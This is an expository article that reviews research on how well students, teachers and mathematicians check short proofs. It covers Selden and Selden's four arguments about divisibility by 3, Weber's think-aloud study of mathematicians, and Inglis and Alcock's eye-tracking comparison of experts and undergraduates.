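# How reliably people check mathematical proofs, and how much training it takes

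## What does it take to check a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Checking a proof means reading it to decide whether it proves the theorem. Researchers in mathematics education, who have run many of the experiments on checking, call this validation. Students validate their own homework, lecturers validate their students' work, and referees validate papers submitted to journals. All of them now also validate arguments written by AI systems. Mathematicians build on theorems without rechecking them because they trust that somebody has checked them properly. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, regard the reliability of checking as a major contributor to the rapid growth of mathematics in the twentieth century. Whether checkers deserve that trust is an empirical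 question, though it is harder to formulate than it seems.

### Informal and formal proof

The proofs in journals and textbooks, which philosophers call informal proofs, mix ordinary prose with symbols and leave many steps for the reader to fill in. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) defines a formal proof as a derivation in a fixed logical system that makes every dependency between axioms and conclusion explicit, so that a machine could in principle check it. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, quoted in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019), linked the two by defining a proof as rigorous if someone has written it out, or could write it out, as a chain of inferences from the standard axioms of set theory. Philosophers dispute whether every sound informal proof corresponds to a formal one in this way. Mathematicians seldom write the formal version.

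Length is one reason proofs are hard to check. Avigad (2019) writes in *Reliability of mathematical inference* that even a straightforward result in elementary number theory can take thousands of inferences from the axioms of set theory. DeDeo and Duede compare two versions of the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent theorem in combinatorics. The informal paper has about 13,000 words and seventeen statements labelled as theorems, lemmas and the like. The formal version has at least 910 declarations, which are pieces of code that each state a theorem, lemma or definition.

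People write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that helps them build the proof and checks every step. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the checking, so users need to trust only the kernel. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

### Why published proofs have gaps

A warrant is the principle that allows one line of a proof to follow from earlier ones, and a gap is a step whose warrant is missing. Hamami points out in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* that on the strictest reading, where a gap occurs wherever the author has not supplied a formal derivation, most of the ordinary proofs that mathematicians regard as complete have gaps.

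Authors often leave such gaps on purpose, while referees limit the number of certain kinds, according to interviews with mathematicians about refereeing in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020). The usual reason for a deliberate gap is that an expert who can fill it in a second may lose track of the argument if the author spells out the step. *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, by Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen, describes a doctoral student who spent two years with his supervisor revising a very detailed first draft into a research paper for other mathematicians.

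How much an author can omit depends on who is reading. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2016), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport examines a four-sentence proof, from Spivak's calculus textbook, that a function is increasing on any interval where its derivative is positive. The proof begins by stating that between any two points there is a third where the derivative equals the average slope. This follows from the mean value theorem, a standard result that the proof does not name. Lamport writes that his own readers would have no trouble with this, but that Spivak was writing for first-year students, for whom the proof is not so easy.

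A gap can also hide a mistake. Hamami uses the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps, which is based on the author's own reasoning. In an enthymematic gap, the author knows the missing steps but leaves them out. In an untraversed gap, the author has never verified directly that the step breaks down into basic inferences. In an inferential gap, the argument the author has in mind is not a proof. These can all look the same on paper, where the author may write only "clearly" or "it follows that". The reader finds out which kind of gap it is by trying to fill it.

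### Checking a single step

Here is a short proof that the square of an odd number is odd.

1. Let n be an odd number, so that n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
3. Therefore n² is odd.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, describe three tasks for anyone who reads such a proof line by line: noticing when a step needs a warrant, inferring the warrant the author intended, and evaluating it. In the step from line 2 to line 3, the reader first has to notice that algebra alone is not enough, because line 2 is an equation and line 3 is the claim that n² is odd. The intended warrant, which the proof leaves unstated, is presumably that any number equal to twice a whole number plus one is odd. To evaluate it, the reader has to see, again without help from the proof, that it is true by the definition of "odd"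 and that it applies here. It applies only if 2k² + 2k is a whole number, which it is, because k is whole and adding or multiplying whole numbers gives whole numbers.

Most readers do all that without being aware of it, but a small change to the proof shows why it matters. Suppose a student writes n² = 2(2k² + 2k + ½) and concludes that n² is even. The algebra is correct, and so is the warrant that twice a whole number is even. But 2k² + 2k + ½ is not a whole number, so the warrant does not apply and the proof fails. This error is easy to notice because the conclusion is absurd. When the conclusion is plausible or true, readers will find the bad step only by checking whether the warrant applies.

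Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, adds that a warrant must be acceptable to the reader's mathematical community as well as true. For example, someone could prove the odd-square theorem in one line by noting that the product of two odd numbers is odd. A research mathematician would accept this. A lecturer who had set the exercise in the first week of a transition-to-proof course, where students learn to read and write proofs, might not, because that line assumes nearly everything the student was supposed to show.

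To accept a step, a reader needs a sound warrant for it, but not necessarily the author's. Inglis and Alcock observe that a reader who rejects a step because its warrant is bad should have the warrant the author intended, since otherwise the objection may be to an argument the author didn't make.

All this makes the checking process longer than the proof itself. Selden and Selden include asking and answering questions, constructing small proofs, recalling definitions, and feelings of rightness or wrongness that the reader may never put into words. Part of checking is following how a proof uses its symbols. An earlier column, *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000), gives the example of a theorem about every number x, where part of the proof begins "Let x be a number". An experienced reader notices whether x has already appeared. If n in line 1 above had earlier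 stood for the number 7, the proof would cover only 7.

### Reading for structure and reading to understand

A proof can be right at every step and still prove the wrong thing. For example, someone asked to prove that if n is odd, then n² is odd might write, "Suppose n² is odd. If n were even, n² would be even. So n is odd." Each step is valid, but the argument proves the converse, that if n² is odd, then n is odd. To catch this, the reader has to compare what the proof assumes and concludes with what the theorem says.

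Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, distinguish line-by-line reading from modular reading, and elsewhere they speak of "zooming in" and "zooming out". A reader who zooms out treats the proof as a few large blocks and checks whether they would establish the theorem if each were sound. Mathematicians say they do both, but self-report is weak evidence about a partly unconscious process, so Inglis and Alcock recorded readers' eye movements instead. Weber and Mejia-Ramos also found that mathematicians can come to trust a proof without checking the argument, by relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read it.

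Checking also differs from comprehension, which means understanding what a proof says, how its parts fit together and where else its method could be used. A student reading a textbook proof normally assumes it is correct and tries to learn from it, and some professionals read proofs the same way. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine research mathematicians, all of whom read published proofs for ideas they could use. Two of them said they assume a proof in a journal is probably correct and do not read it to check.

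*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2012) sets out how to test the components of proof comprehension. Some are closely related to checking, such as knowing what the statements mean and how one follows from another. Others are less closely related: knowing the high-level idea, the main modules, the method, and how the proof works out on a specific example. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) notes that it is not unusual for mathematicians to feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. The reverse also happens, when a reader who sees the idea behind a proof misses a false line because the idea is so clearly good. A test of comprehension is therefore a poor substitute for a test of checking.

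### Two ways of being wrong

A checker who has to say yes or no can err in two directions.

| | The argument is a valid proof | The argument is not a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader accepts it** | Correct verdict | False acceptance |
| **The reader rejects it** | False rejection | Correct verdict |

The harm from a checking mistake depends on the setting. A referee who accepts a flawed proof puts an error into the literature, where other people may build on it, while a student loses marks if a lecturer rejects a correct proof.

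A single percentage of correct verdicts doesn't show whether a reader tends to accept invalid proofs or reject valid ones. Selden and Selden gave undergraduates four arguments for the theorem that if 3 divides n² then 3 divides n, and only one was a proof. A student who rejected all four would have been right about three of them. If three of the four had been proofs, a student who accepted everything would have scored the same without detecting any errors. Knowing that the theorem is true doesn't help a reader pick out the proof either, since all four arguments were for the same statement.

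### Agreement and accuracy

Finding out whether two checkers agree is much easier than finding out whether they are right. The agreement rate is the share of proofs on which they give the same verdict. Suppose two checkers read ten proofs, five of them invalid, and both accept all ten. Their agreement rate is 100%, but they are right about only half the proofs. This is plausible because people with the same training are liable to overlook the same things.

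The rate at which two readers disagree sets a minimum for how often they are wrong. If each argument either is or is not a proof, then exactly one reader is mistaken whenever the two disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. Readers who disagree on 20 per cent of arguments are therefore wrong, on average, at least 10 per cent of the time. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because both readers can be wrong about the same argument.

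Measuring accuracy directly requires an answer key, which usually comes from experts. Selden and Selden decided themselves which of their four arguments was the proof. Weber reused those four in his study of eight mathematicians and added four harder ones. Of the harder ones, two were published in the *American Mathematical Monthly* and he counted them as valid, one came from a colleague, and he built the last as an invalid foil. When the subjects are also research mathematicians, the study compares one group of experts' judgments with another's. This circularity can cause problems even with short arguments, but it is milder for them because anyone can expand the steps until nothing is left to doubt, and an experimenter who planted a false step knows it is there.

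DeDeo and Duede give an example of a plainly incorrect proof of a true theorem, that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime. Multiply all the numbers up to N together and add one to get M. No number from 2 to N divides M; therefore M is prime; but M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. They fault the words "therefore M is prime", and the inference is false as a general principle. For N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. But the proof assumes that N is the largest prime, and if it were, every number above 1 that is not itself prime would have a prime factor no larger than N. M has no such factor, so M would have to be prime. A reader who takes the step to rely on that assumption can accept the proof, while a reader who takes it as a general principle has to reject it. The first reader's answer counts as a false acceptance under DeDeo and Duede's key, which seems harsh.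 A proof assistant would not settle the matter by itself because, as they say, a correct formal proof of the theorem in Lean is no evidence about this particular argument for it.

The standard a proof must meet can also vary. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante showed nine mathematicians arguments supposedly written by either colleagues or undergraduates. Most accepted an argument from a colleague but were more critical of the identical argument from a student. Greiffenhagen studied peer review of research mathematics, using 95 interviews with journal editors and more than 100 referee reports and other review correspondence. He found that disagreements can arise over whether the gaps in an argument are so large that it is not a proof. Some apparent checking errors may therefore be disagreements about how much an author can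 leave out.

### When is a judgement robust?

Because accuracy is hard to establish, much of the evidence is about whether judgements are robust, meaning that they stay the same under changes that shouldn't affect them. "Robust" has three meanings here.

One is that competent checkers reach the same verdict. It matters here whether they have discussed the proof with each other. Selden and Selden report from experience that two mathematicians who disagree about a proof will often go through it together, and typically either expand it until both accept it or find a mistake that neither can repair. Agreement after discussion is compatible with a good deal of disagreement beforehand, and most checking is done alone.

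The verdict on a proof should also survive challenge. In an essay on reliability, Avigad argues that anyone who presents an informal proof should be ready for questions such as "How is this term defined?" and "Why does this claim follow?" Each answer invites more questions, but if the proof is correct and its defender is capable enough, they end at terms and inferences that everyone shares. A verdict that survives this questioning is more reliable than a first impression, provided someone asked the hard questions, since a paper may have met no objections only because no one has read it closely.

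The last requirement is that the verdict hold up when the argument was written to convince. Weber cites definitions of a proof as an argument that would convince a reasonable sceptic, or even an enemy. These definitions assume that the reader resists and that the writer must overcome the resistance honestly. But a writer may care more about acceptance than correctness, like a student who wants the marks and can't find the missing step. Such a writer can put the weak point where readers rarely look, or surround it with correct, routine algebra. A whole panel may then agree on a false verdict, because the bad step looked natural to all of them for the same reason.

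## How well do students and teachers check short proofs?

Students and schoolteachers mostly deal with proofs a few lines long, for which the right verdict is usually clear. Selden and Selden took their four arguments from a take-home test that students had done in an earlier year. All four are meant to prove that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n.

### Four arguments for one theorem

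The eight undergraduates who judged these arguments were the entire class of a transition-to-proof course at an American state university, and were about a third of the way through it. Four were training to teach in secondary schools. In interviews of about an hour, each student first tried to prove the theorem, and two succeeded. The students then read the arguments one at a time, thinking aloud and deciding whether each was a proof, though they could say they were unsure. Finally they reread all four together and had to give a definite answer on each. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked and answered questions throughout but never told them whether an argument was a proof.

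Selden and Selden gave the arguments names, which the students did not see. *The Real Thing* is the valid one. Its author supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 in the first case and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1 in the second. Either way, n² is one more than a multiple of 3, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that n² is a multiple of 3.

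*The Gap* rewrites n² = 3x as n × n = 3x and concludes that 3 divides n. This follows because 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the argument mentions neither fact. Without them, the same reasoning would apply to 4, where the result is false, since 4 divides 2 × 2 but not 2. Selden and Selden comment that filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. A reader who knows the fact about primes could fill it in a moment, so this is the most debatable of the three arguments they count as invalid.

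In *The Converse*, the author supposes that n² is a multiple of 3 and immediately writes n = 3m, which assumes the theorem's conclusion, that n is a multiple of 3. The algebra that follows, n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), is correct. Once a slip in the last line is corrected, the argument proves the converse of the theorem, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too.

*Errors Galore* treats odd and even values of n² separately, although being odd or even has nothing to do with being a multiple of 3. In the odd case, the author replaces n² with (3n + 1)², using n for two different numbers, and concludes that n² is divisible by 3, which was the assumption. In the even case, the author writes n² = 3n(3n) and concludes that n is a multiple of 3, but the equation only shows that n² is a multiple of 3.

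The table shows how many of the eight students were right about each argument, at the start of the first reading and at the end of the second.

| Argument | Is it a proof? | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Real Thing | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| The Gap | No | 4 | 6 |
| The Converse | No | 2 | 7 |
| Errors Galore | No | 4 | 5 |
| All four | | 15 of 32 | 26 of 32 |

Selden and Selden describe the first verdicts as no better than chance. That is a little harsh, because they count nine "unsure" answers as failures. Of the 23 definite verdicts, 15 (65 per cent) were right.

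All eight wrong verdicts at the start came from students accepting faulty arguments, as did the six that remained at the end. No one initially rejected The Real Thing, although three students were unsure about it. The students were poor at catching mistakes at first, rejecting a faulty argument only 10 times out of 24.

### What changed the students' minds

By the end, the students had rejected the faulty arguments 18 times out of 24, without any lesson in checking. Much of the overall improvement came from the disappearance of "unsure" answers, partly because the interviewer stopped allowing them. The number of wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six. On the Converse, however, students who had accepted the argument changed their minds. Four thought it was a proof at first, and only one did at the end.

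One of the students who changed their minds was KC, as Selden and Selden call her. She read The Converse aloud and said, "I think that's a proof." The interviewer asked her to explain, and they discussed the algebra and the wording for some time. KC then remarked that the author had shown something about m, not about n. After 30 seconds of silence, she said it was not a proof. When the interviewer asked where m had come from, she saw that the author should have started from n² = 3m, not n = 3m.

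Selden and Selden credit most of the improvement to conversations like this one, which they think led students to look again at parts of an argument they had passed over. But the students were also reading the arguments a second time, and by then they had seen four arguments for the same theorem. The study can't separate these effects because all eight students had the same kind of interview, and none reread the arguments without one.

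Talking to the interviewer could also mislead students. One student, JB, objected that the equation n² = 9n² in Errors Galore made no sense, and said he didn't think the argument was a proof. The interviewer suggested that the author might have meant 9m². JB agreed, kept working, and decided after 15 minutes in all that the argument was a proof with the variable renamed. His objection was sound, but once he had fixed the notation he found nothing else wrong and missed the faulty inference.

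### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

People can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reasons, so counting only their verdicts can overstate how well they check proofs. In 2005 Lara Alcock and Keith Weber asked thirteen mathematics majors to assess a flawed proof in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. Weber later reported that six (46 per cent) rejected it, but only two (15 per cent) did so for legitimate mathematical reasons.

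The same thing happened in Selden and Selden's interviews. A student called MM judged two arguments by how well she understood them. She correctly rejected The Gap, but the reason she wrote down was "I don't understand the reasoning". She wrongly accepted The Converse because it was the easiest for her to understand.

Weber says that most of the students in the 2005 study did not infer and check warrants. As an invented example from analysis, suppose a proof shows that every term of a sequence is larger than the one before, and concludes that the terms grow without limit. Both statements may be true of that sequence, in which case a student who checks only whether each statement is true will find nothing wrong. But the warrant, that every increasing sequence grows without limit, is false, because the terms of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep increasing but never reach 1.

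Thirteen students are too few to establish a rate. Even if they had been a random sample of mathematics majors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who could reject the proof for a good reason would run from about 2 to 45 per cent. The result also depends on which proof the researchers chose. At first, the number of Selden and Selden's eight students who judged a proof correctly ranged from two for The Converse to five for The Real Thing. Samples of this size can show that people who have chosen to study mathematics make these mistakes, and how they come to make them.

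### Teachers

Qualified teachers also make mistakes when checking proofs. Knuth (2002), in *Secondary School Mathematics Teachers' Conceptions of Proof*, interviewed sixteen practising secondary teachers and set them written tasks about proof. According to Weber, these teachers were highly qualified, yet they had serious difficulty checking proofs, and many were prepared to accept flawed arguments. Sixteen teachers are too few to show how common this is among teachers in general, but the results suggest that good qualifications and classroom experience are not enough to prevent such mistakes.

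In a larger study, *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, Martin and Harel (1989) asked 101 trainee elementary school teachers to judge arguments for either a familiar or an unfamiliar statement. Some arguments were deductive, and others were inductive, which here means that they supported a general claim by checking examples. More than half of the trainees accepted an inductive argument as a valid proof, and over a third accepted both an inductive argument and a correct deductive one.

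The trainees' verdicts on the deductive arguments better show how well they could check proofs. More than 60 per cent accepted a correct deduction, while 38 per cent accepted an incorrect one when the statement was familiar and 52 per cent did when it was unfamiliar. So the trainees were only somewhat more likely to accept a correct deduction than an incorrect one, at least when the statement was unfamiliar.

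### Do they know what a proof is?

Someone who accepts a few examples as proof of a general claim may not know what a proof is. That could explain much of what Martin and Harel found, but it fits mathematics students less well. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis review several studies in which students recognized the limits of examples. In one, high-school students often chose an argument from examples as most like their own, but most of them knew its limitations. In another, by Segal, undergraduates became less inclined to accept such arguments as proofs during their first year. In Weber's *Mathematics Majors' Perceptions of Conviction, Validity, and Proof* (2010), mathematics majors found an argument from examples both invalid and unconvincing.

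Zhen, Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2015) found in *Mathematics majors' perceptions of the admissibility of graphical inferences in proofs* that most of the mathematics majors they studied did not think a proof could rely on how a graph looks.

The majors in Weber's study rejected mere examples as proofs but still accepted faulty deductions. Hodds and colleagues report that some of them did not check whether a proof's assumptions were appropriate, and that they checked whether statements were correct but not the principles used to derive them. In studies published in 2009 and 2013, Ko and Knuth also found that undergraduates accepted invalid deductions. Students can know that a proof has to be deductive and still be unable to tell a good deduction from a bad one.

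### The look of a proof and the feeling of understanding

Segal's first-year students learned to distrust examples, but they also became more likely to accept both a valid and an invalid argument that used general notation and looked deductive. They seem to have learned what a proof looks like before they learned how to check one. According to Weber, who gives no figures, Martin and Harel similarly found that trainee teachers would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format, with statements in one column and reasons in the other, but reject valid proofs written as paragraphs.

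Selden and Selden's students also noticed details more than structure. In Errors Galore, five of the eight commented on notation such as n² = 9n², and four pointed out that 3n + 1 is not the way to write an odd number. Most spent considerable time on the line with the most mistakes, even though that line could not affect whether the argument was a proof. Only two students observed that The Converse proved the converse of the theorem. Its algebra is tidy, and at first more students accepted it than either of the other faulty arguments. Inglis and Alcock's eye-movement recordings likewise show that undergraduates give more of their attention to algebra, and less to the surrounding words, than mathematicians do.

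Interviewees commonly judged an argument as MM did, by whether it made sense to them. Another small study shows that this can be a poor guide. In *Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (2009), the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics gave 24 number theory students ten arguments that Weber had chosen for a test. Fourteen of the students were taking an inquiry-based course and ten an ordinary one. They rated each argument from 1 to 5 on several questions.

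| Average rating | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| How well they understood it, inquiry-based course | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| How well they understood it, ordinary course | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| How convinced they were, inquiry-based course | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| How convinced they were, ordinary course | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The students felt they understood the invalid arguments about as well as the valid ones. They found the invalid arguments less convincing, which shows that they noticed some of the flaws, but they still rated them 3 or more on average. Between 79 and 86 per cent of the inquiry-based students accepted the valid arguments as proofs, as did between 60 and 90 per cent of the others, so false rejection was not negligible. The students were volunteers and good at mathematics, and the evaluators warn that weaker students might give different results.

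Selden and Selden suspect that a feeling of understanding is a useful guide for mathematicians, because their sense of understanding an argument includes its being correct. Students have had little chance to develop this sense, because they mostly read proofs that they trust and blame themselves for any difficulty. In The Gap, KC found the hole in the argument when she could not get from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n", but at first she wondered whether she had failed to understand something.

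### Not enough mathematics, or not enough care?

KC's difficulty with The Gap depends partly on mathematical knowledge. To see why the step fails, it helps to know an example such as 4, which divides 2² but not 2. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, a 2025 psychology paper, offers some support for this. It concludes that deductive reasoning in mathematics is partly a domain-specific skill, because people rely on examples when they reason and can use only the examples they know. It also cites earlier work showing that people accept an inference more readily when it has few or no counterexamples. A student who has met few sequences will accept a false claim about them for the same reason.

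Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the other mistakes. Selden and Selden gave every student a sheet stating that each positive whole number has the form 3n, 3n + 1 or 3n + 2, that only numbers of the form 3n are multiples of 3, and that no number is of two kinds at once. Those facts are most of what a reader needs to follow The Real Thing. Spotting the error in The Converse takes even less knowledge, since the reader only has to compare what the proof assumes with what the theorem says. The two students who noticed it were the same two who had proved the theorem themselves. Perhaps they knew more mathematics, or perhaps working on a proof had made them remember what they were supposed to show. But one of them wrongly thought that Errors Galore also proved the converse, apparently because it reminded her of a false start in her own attempt.

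Hodds and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that students don't read proofs thoroughly. They cite a 2009 study in which Weber found that students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and that some did not think they were responsible for resolving their confusion. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, mention students who accepted a proof of the converse and later admitted that they had not read the theorem first. They add that undergraduates, unlike their lecturers, often believe a reader can expect to understand a proof within 15 minutes and without constructing extra justifications, which would give them little reason to look for missing warrants.

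If carelessness is the main problem, getting students to read more closely should help. Later work on reading training suggests that it does, and so does the students' improvement during Selden and Selden's interviews. That improvement is also evidence against the possibility, which Hodds and colleagues raise and reject, that many students are incapable of reasoning correctly about proofs.

But care in the ordinary sense can't be the whole answer. JB was careful with Errors Galore, and some students in Weber's 2009 study were willing to accept an argument even after finding a logical flaw in it. Selden and Selden's students said that they went step by step, reread, and made sure that everything had support, which is roughly what a lecturer would tell them to do. Several also said they would try an argument out on an example, but few did so in the interview.

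The students seem to have been unsure where to direct their effort. Selden and Selden recommend that students pay more attention to the "proof framework", the opening and closing lines that any proof of a given theorem needs. For this theorem, a direct proof would begin by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 and end with n being a multiple of 3. Selden and Selden suspect that students could learn to check the framework fairly easily, because doing so doesn't require a deep understanding of the mathematics in between. However, the opening line of The Converse would pass this check, because the mistake is in the second line.

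## How do mathematicians check a short proof, and do they agree?

Weber gave the same four arguments to eight mathematicians, all professors at a regional university in the southern United States. They all published research and had refereed for journals. Their fields included topology, real analysis, algebra and combinatorics, but none specialised in number theory. He told them that students on a transition-to-proof course had written the arguments, and asked them to think aloud as they decided whether each was a valid proof. They took five to twenty minutes to check all four, and six finished in under ten.

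Weber then gave them four harder arguments, which he said a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. One showed that an odd perfect number must leave a remainder of 1 or 9 when divided by 12. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1 + 2 + 3.) Another was a deliberately invalid proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. The other two were about when 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 and when −3 is a square in arithmetic modulo a prime. Weber allowed 45 minutes for this part, so only three mathematicians read the argument about 3ⁿ − 1 and only two read the one about −3.

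| Argument | Answer key | Accepted | Rejected | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors Galore | Invalid | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The Real Thing | Valid | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The Gap | Invalid | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| The Converse | Invalid | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Odd perfect numbers | Valid | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Primes of the form 4k + 1 | Invalid | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| When 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 | Valid | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 as a square | Valid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

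By Selden and Selden's answer key, 28 of the mathematicians' 32 judgments of the student arguments were correct. Selden and Selden's students got only two fewer right by the end of their interviews, but all their remaining mistakes were accepting invalid arguments, whereas no mathematician accepted Errors Galore or The Converse. One mathematician rejected The Real Thing because its first three lines were awkward. The other three judgments that differed from the key were about The Gap, where the key is debatable.

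Every firm verdict on the harder arguments matched Weber's answer key. Four mathematicians gave no firm verdict on the perfect-number argument because they could not tell whether one of its assertions was justified, though one of them called the argument "probably valid".

### Structure first, then the steps

Seven of the eight mathematicians began by working out what kind of proof they were reading, mainly from its assumptions. Errors Galore opens by assuming that n² is odd, which is not an assumption of the theorem. One mathematician inferred that the proof was split into cases and looked further down for the even case. Another rejected The Converse after reading its second line, because it assumed the conclusion. Most of Selden and Selden's students had missed this error on their first reading.

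These seven went through the individual steps only when the structure seemed acceptable. The eighth, whom Weber calls Mathematician A, went straight to the steps every time.

### How they settled a doubtful step

Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician had to judge an assertion. The mathematicians accepted the assertion without comment in 122 cases, rejected it in 20 and could not decide in 6. In the other 77, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept it. All but six of those 77 cases came from the harder arguments.

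| How the mathematician settled the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| Constructed a sub-proof | 15 |
| Gave an informal reason | 33 |
| Worked through one example and saw why it held in general | 7 |
| Looked for a counterexample and failed to find one | 6 |
| Noticed a pattern in several examples | 4 |
| Checked a single example | 2 |
| Something else | 10 |

In 19 of the 77 cases, a mathematician accepted a general claim after looking only at examples, although mathematicians would not accept a theorem on that basis.

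Two mathematicians checked the same line of the perfect-number argument in different ways. The line states that a number leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. Mathematician A reasoned that such a number is odd, squared 2k + 1, and got 4(k² + k) + 1, so the square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1. Weber counts this as a sub-proof. Mathematician H squared 5, 6, 7 and 8 and got remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0. He guessed that squares leave only 0 or 1, tried 24 as a further test, and accepted the line. He said afterwards that he would not ordinarily use examples to check a proof, but that they were easier to use in number theory.

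In a third case, Mathematician D used an example to find a general reason. The perfect-number argument adds up the divisors of n in pairs, matching each divisor d with n/d. He did not understand this line, so he tried it on 8, whose divisors pair off as 1 with 8 and 2 with 4. He then saw that one member of each pair must be smaller than the square root of n and the other larger. Weber notes that 8 does not satisfy the argument's assumption that n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The example still works because the pairing only requires that n is not a perfect square.

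Other checks were much less thorough. Mathematician E checked the true claim that every positive whole number is a power of 2 multiplied by an odd number. He tried some powers of 2, some odd numbers and then 6, which he factorised wrongly aloud, and decided that the claim sounded reasonable. He accepted another true claim, that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 whenever a is even, after trying only a = 2.

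Weber suggests two explanations for this. The mathematicians may have seen how to turn their examples into a deductive argument but not bothered to do so, or they may have been confident enough to read on without one. He did not ask them how certain they were, so it is impossible to tell from his data which explanation is right. He finds it harder to apply the first explanation to pattern-spotting, but it would work for Mathematician H. The remainder when a square is divided by 4 depends only on the remainder of the number being squared, and H's four examples, 5, 6, 7 and 8, cover all four possible remainders. They therefore amount to a complete proof by cases, whether or not he realised it.

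The second explanation fits Mathematician E better, and the habit it describes could lead people to accept invalid proofs. Someone who tests n² + n + 41 on small whole numbers will get a prime every time until n reaches 40, when the value is 41 × 41. Weber's foil was much easier to catch by trying examples. Its false line is that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. This is true of 5 but not of the next such number, 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

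The proofs were all in number theory, and the mathematicians reading them worked in other fields. Several said they would read differently in their own field. Mathematician H said that in his own field he had a large stock of examples and a reliable intuition, but in an unfamiliar one he had to check every step logically. Mathematician A, by contrast, said he would work through a proof more carefully in his own field and would be inclined simply to believe one in a field he did not know.

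### What mathematicians look at

Thinking aloud doesn't reveal what readers do unconsciously, and it may change how they read. It might even make them better at checking, since other research has found that people understand a text better when they explain it to themselves. Inglis and Alcock therefore left their participants alone with a screen with built-in eye-tracking cameras. The participants were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates from Loughborough University in England. They read Selden and Selden's four arguments, Weber's foil about primes and a new calculus argument, taking as long as they liked over each.

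The two groups did not differ significantly in the total time they took. They also spent similar amounts of time looking at formulae, averaging 349 seconds for the mathematicians and 370 for the students. But the mathematicians spent longer on the words, so formulae took up 45 per cent of their viewing time, compared with 55 per cent of the students'. Authors use words to explain what follows from what, so Inglis and Alcock take this as a sign that the students gave less attention to the logic. The students may also have found the algebra harder to take in, since their eyes rested on a formula for an average of 433 milliseconds at a time, compared with 343 for the mathematicians.

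The mathematicians also moved between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the students. Nearly all of the difference came from going back and forth between neighbouring lines, as you would expect if they were looking for why each line follows from the one before.

To test that idea, Inglis and Alcock classified each move from one line to the next in the argument about primes by whether it needed a warrant, and counted how often a reader looked from a line to the previous one and back again. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a warrant was needed than where it was not, and the students 5.0 more times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because six of the eight moves needed a warrant and the counts appear to be totals, so someone who looked back more often everywhere would also show a bigger difference. Eye movements also cannot show why a person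 looked back, or whether they found what they were looking for.

The recordings showed that the mathematicians at Loughborough had, on average, used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line of an argument, and the students had used two-thirds. This contradicts what several of Weber's participants had told him, that they first go through a proof quickly to get the big picture and then return for the details. Readers who did this would reach the last line early. The result was the same for The Real Thing, even though it is a proof by contradiction with two cases and so has some structure to survey.

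Inglis and Alcock consider three explanations. Weber's participants may have been describing how they read to understand a proof rather than how they check one. The arguments may have been too short to need an overview. Or the mathematicians may have been wrong about their own habits, as experts in many fields are. The last explanation was true of one Loughborough mathematician, who said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, although her eye movements showed that she had not. An average could still hide a few people who did skim.

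This doesn't rule out the structural check that Weber observed, because mathematicians who read in order can usually identify the type of proof from its opening assumptions. Weber told Inglis and Alcock that nobody in his think-aloud recordings had skimmed a proof before reading it either.

### Where mathematicians split

After each argument, Inglis and Alcock's participants had to choose "valid" or "invalid".

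| Argument | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Students accepting (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors Galore | 0 | 9 |
| The Real Thing | 7 | 11 |
| The Gap | 5 | 4 |
| The Converse | 0 | 11 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| Primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

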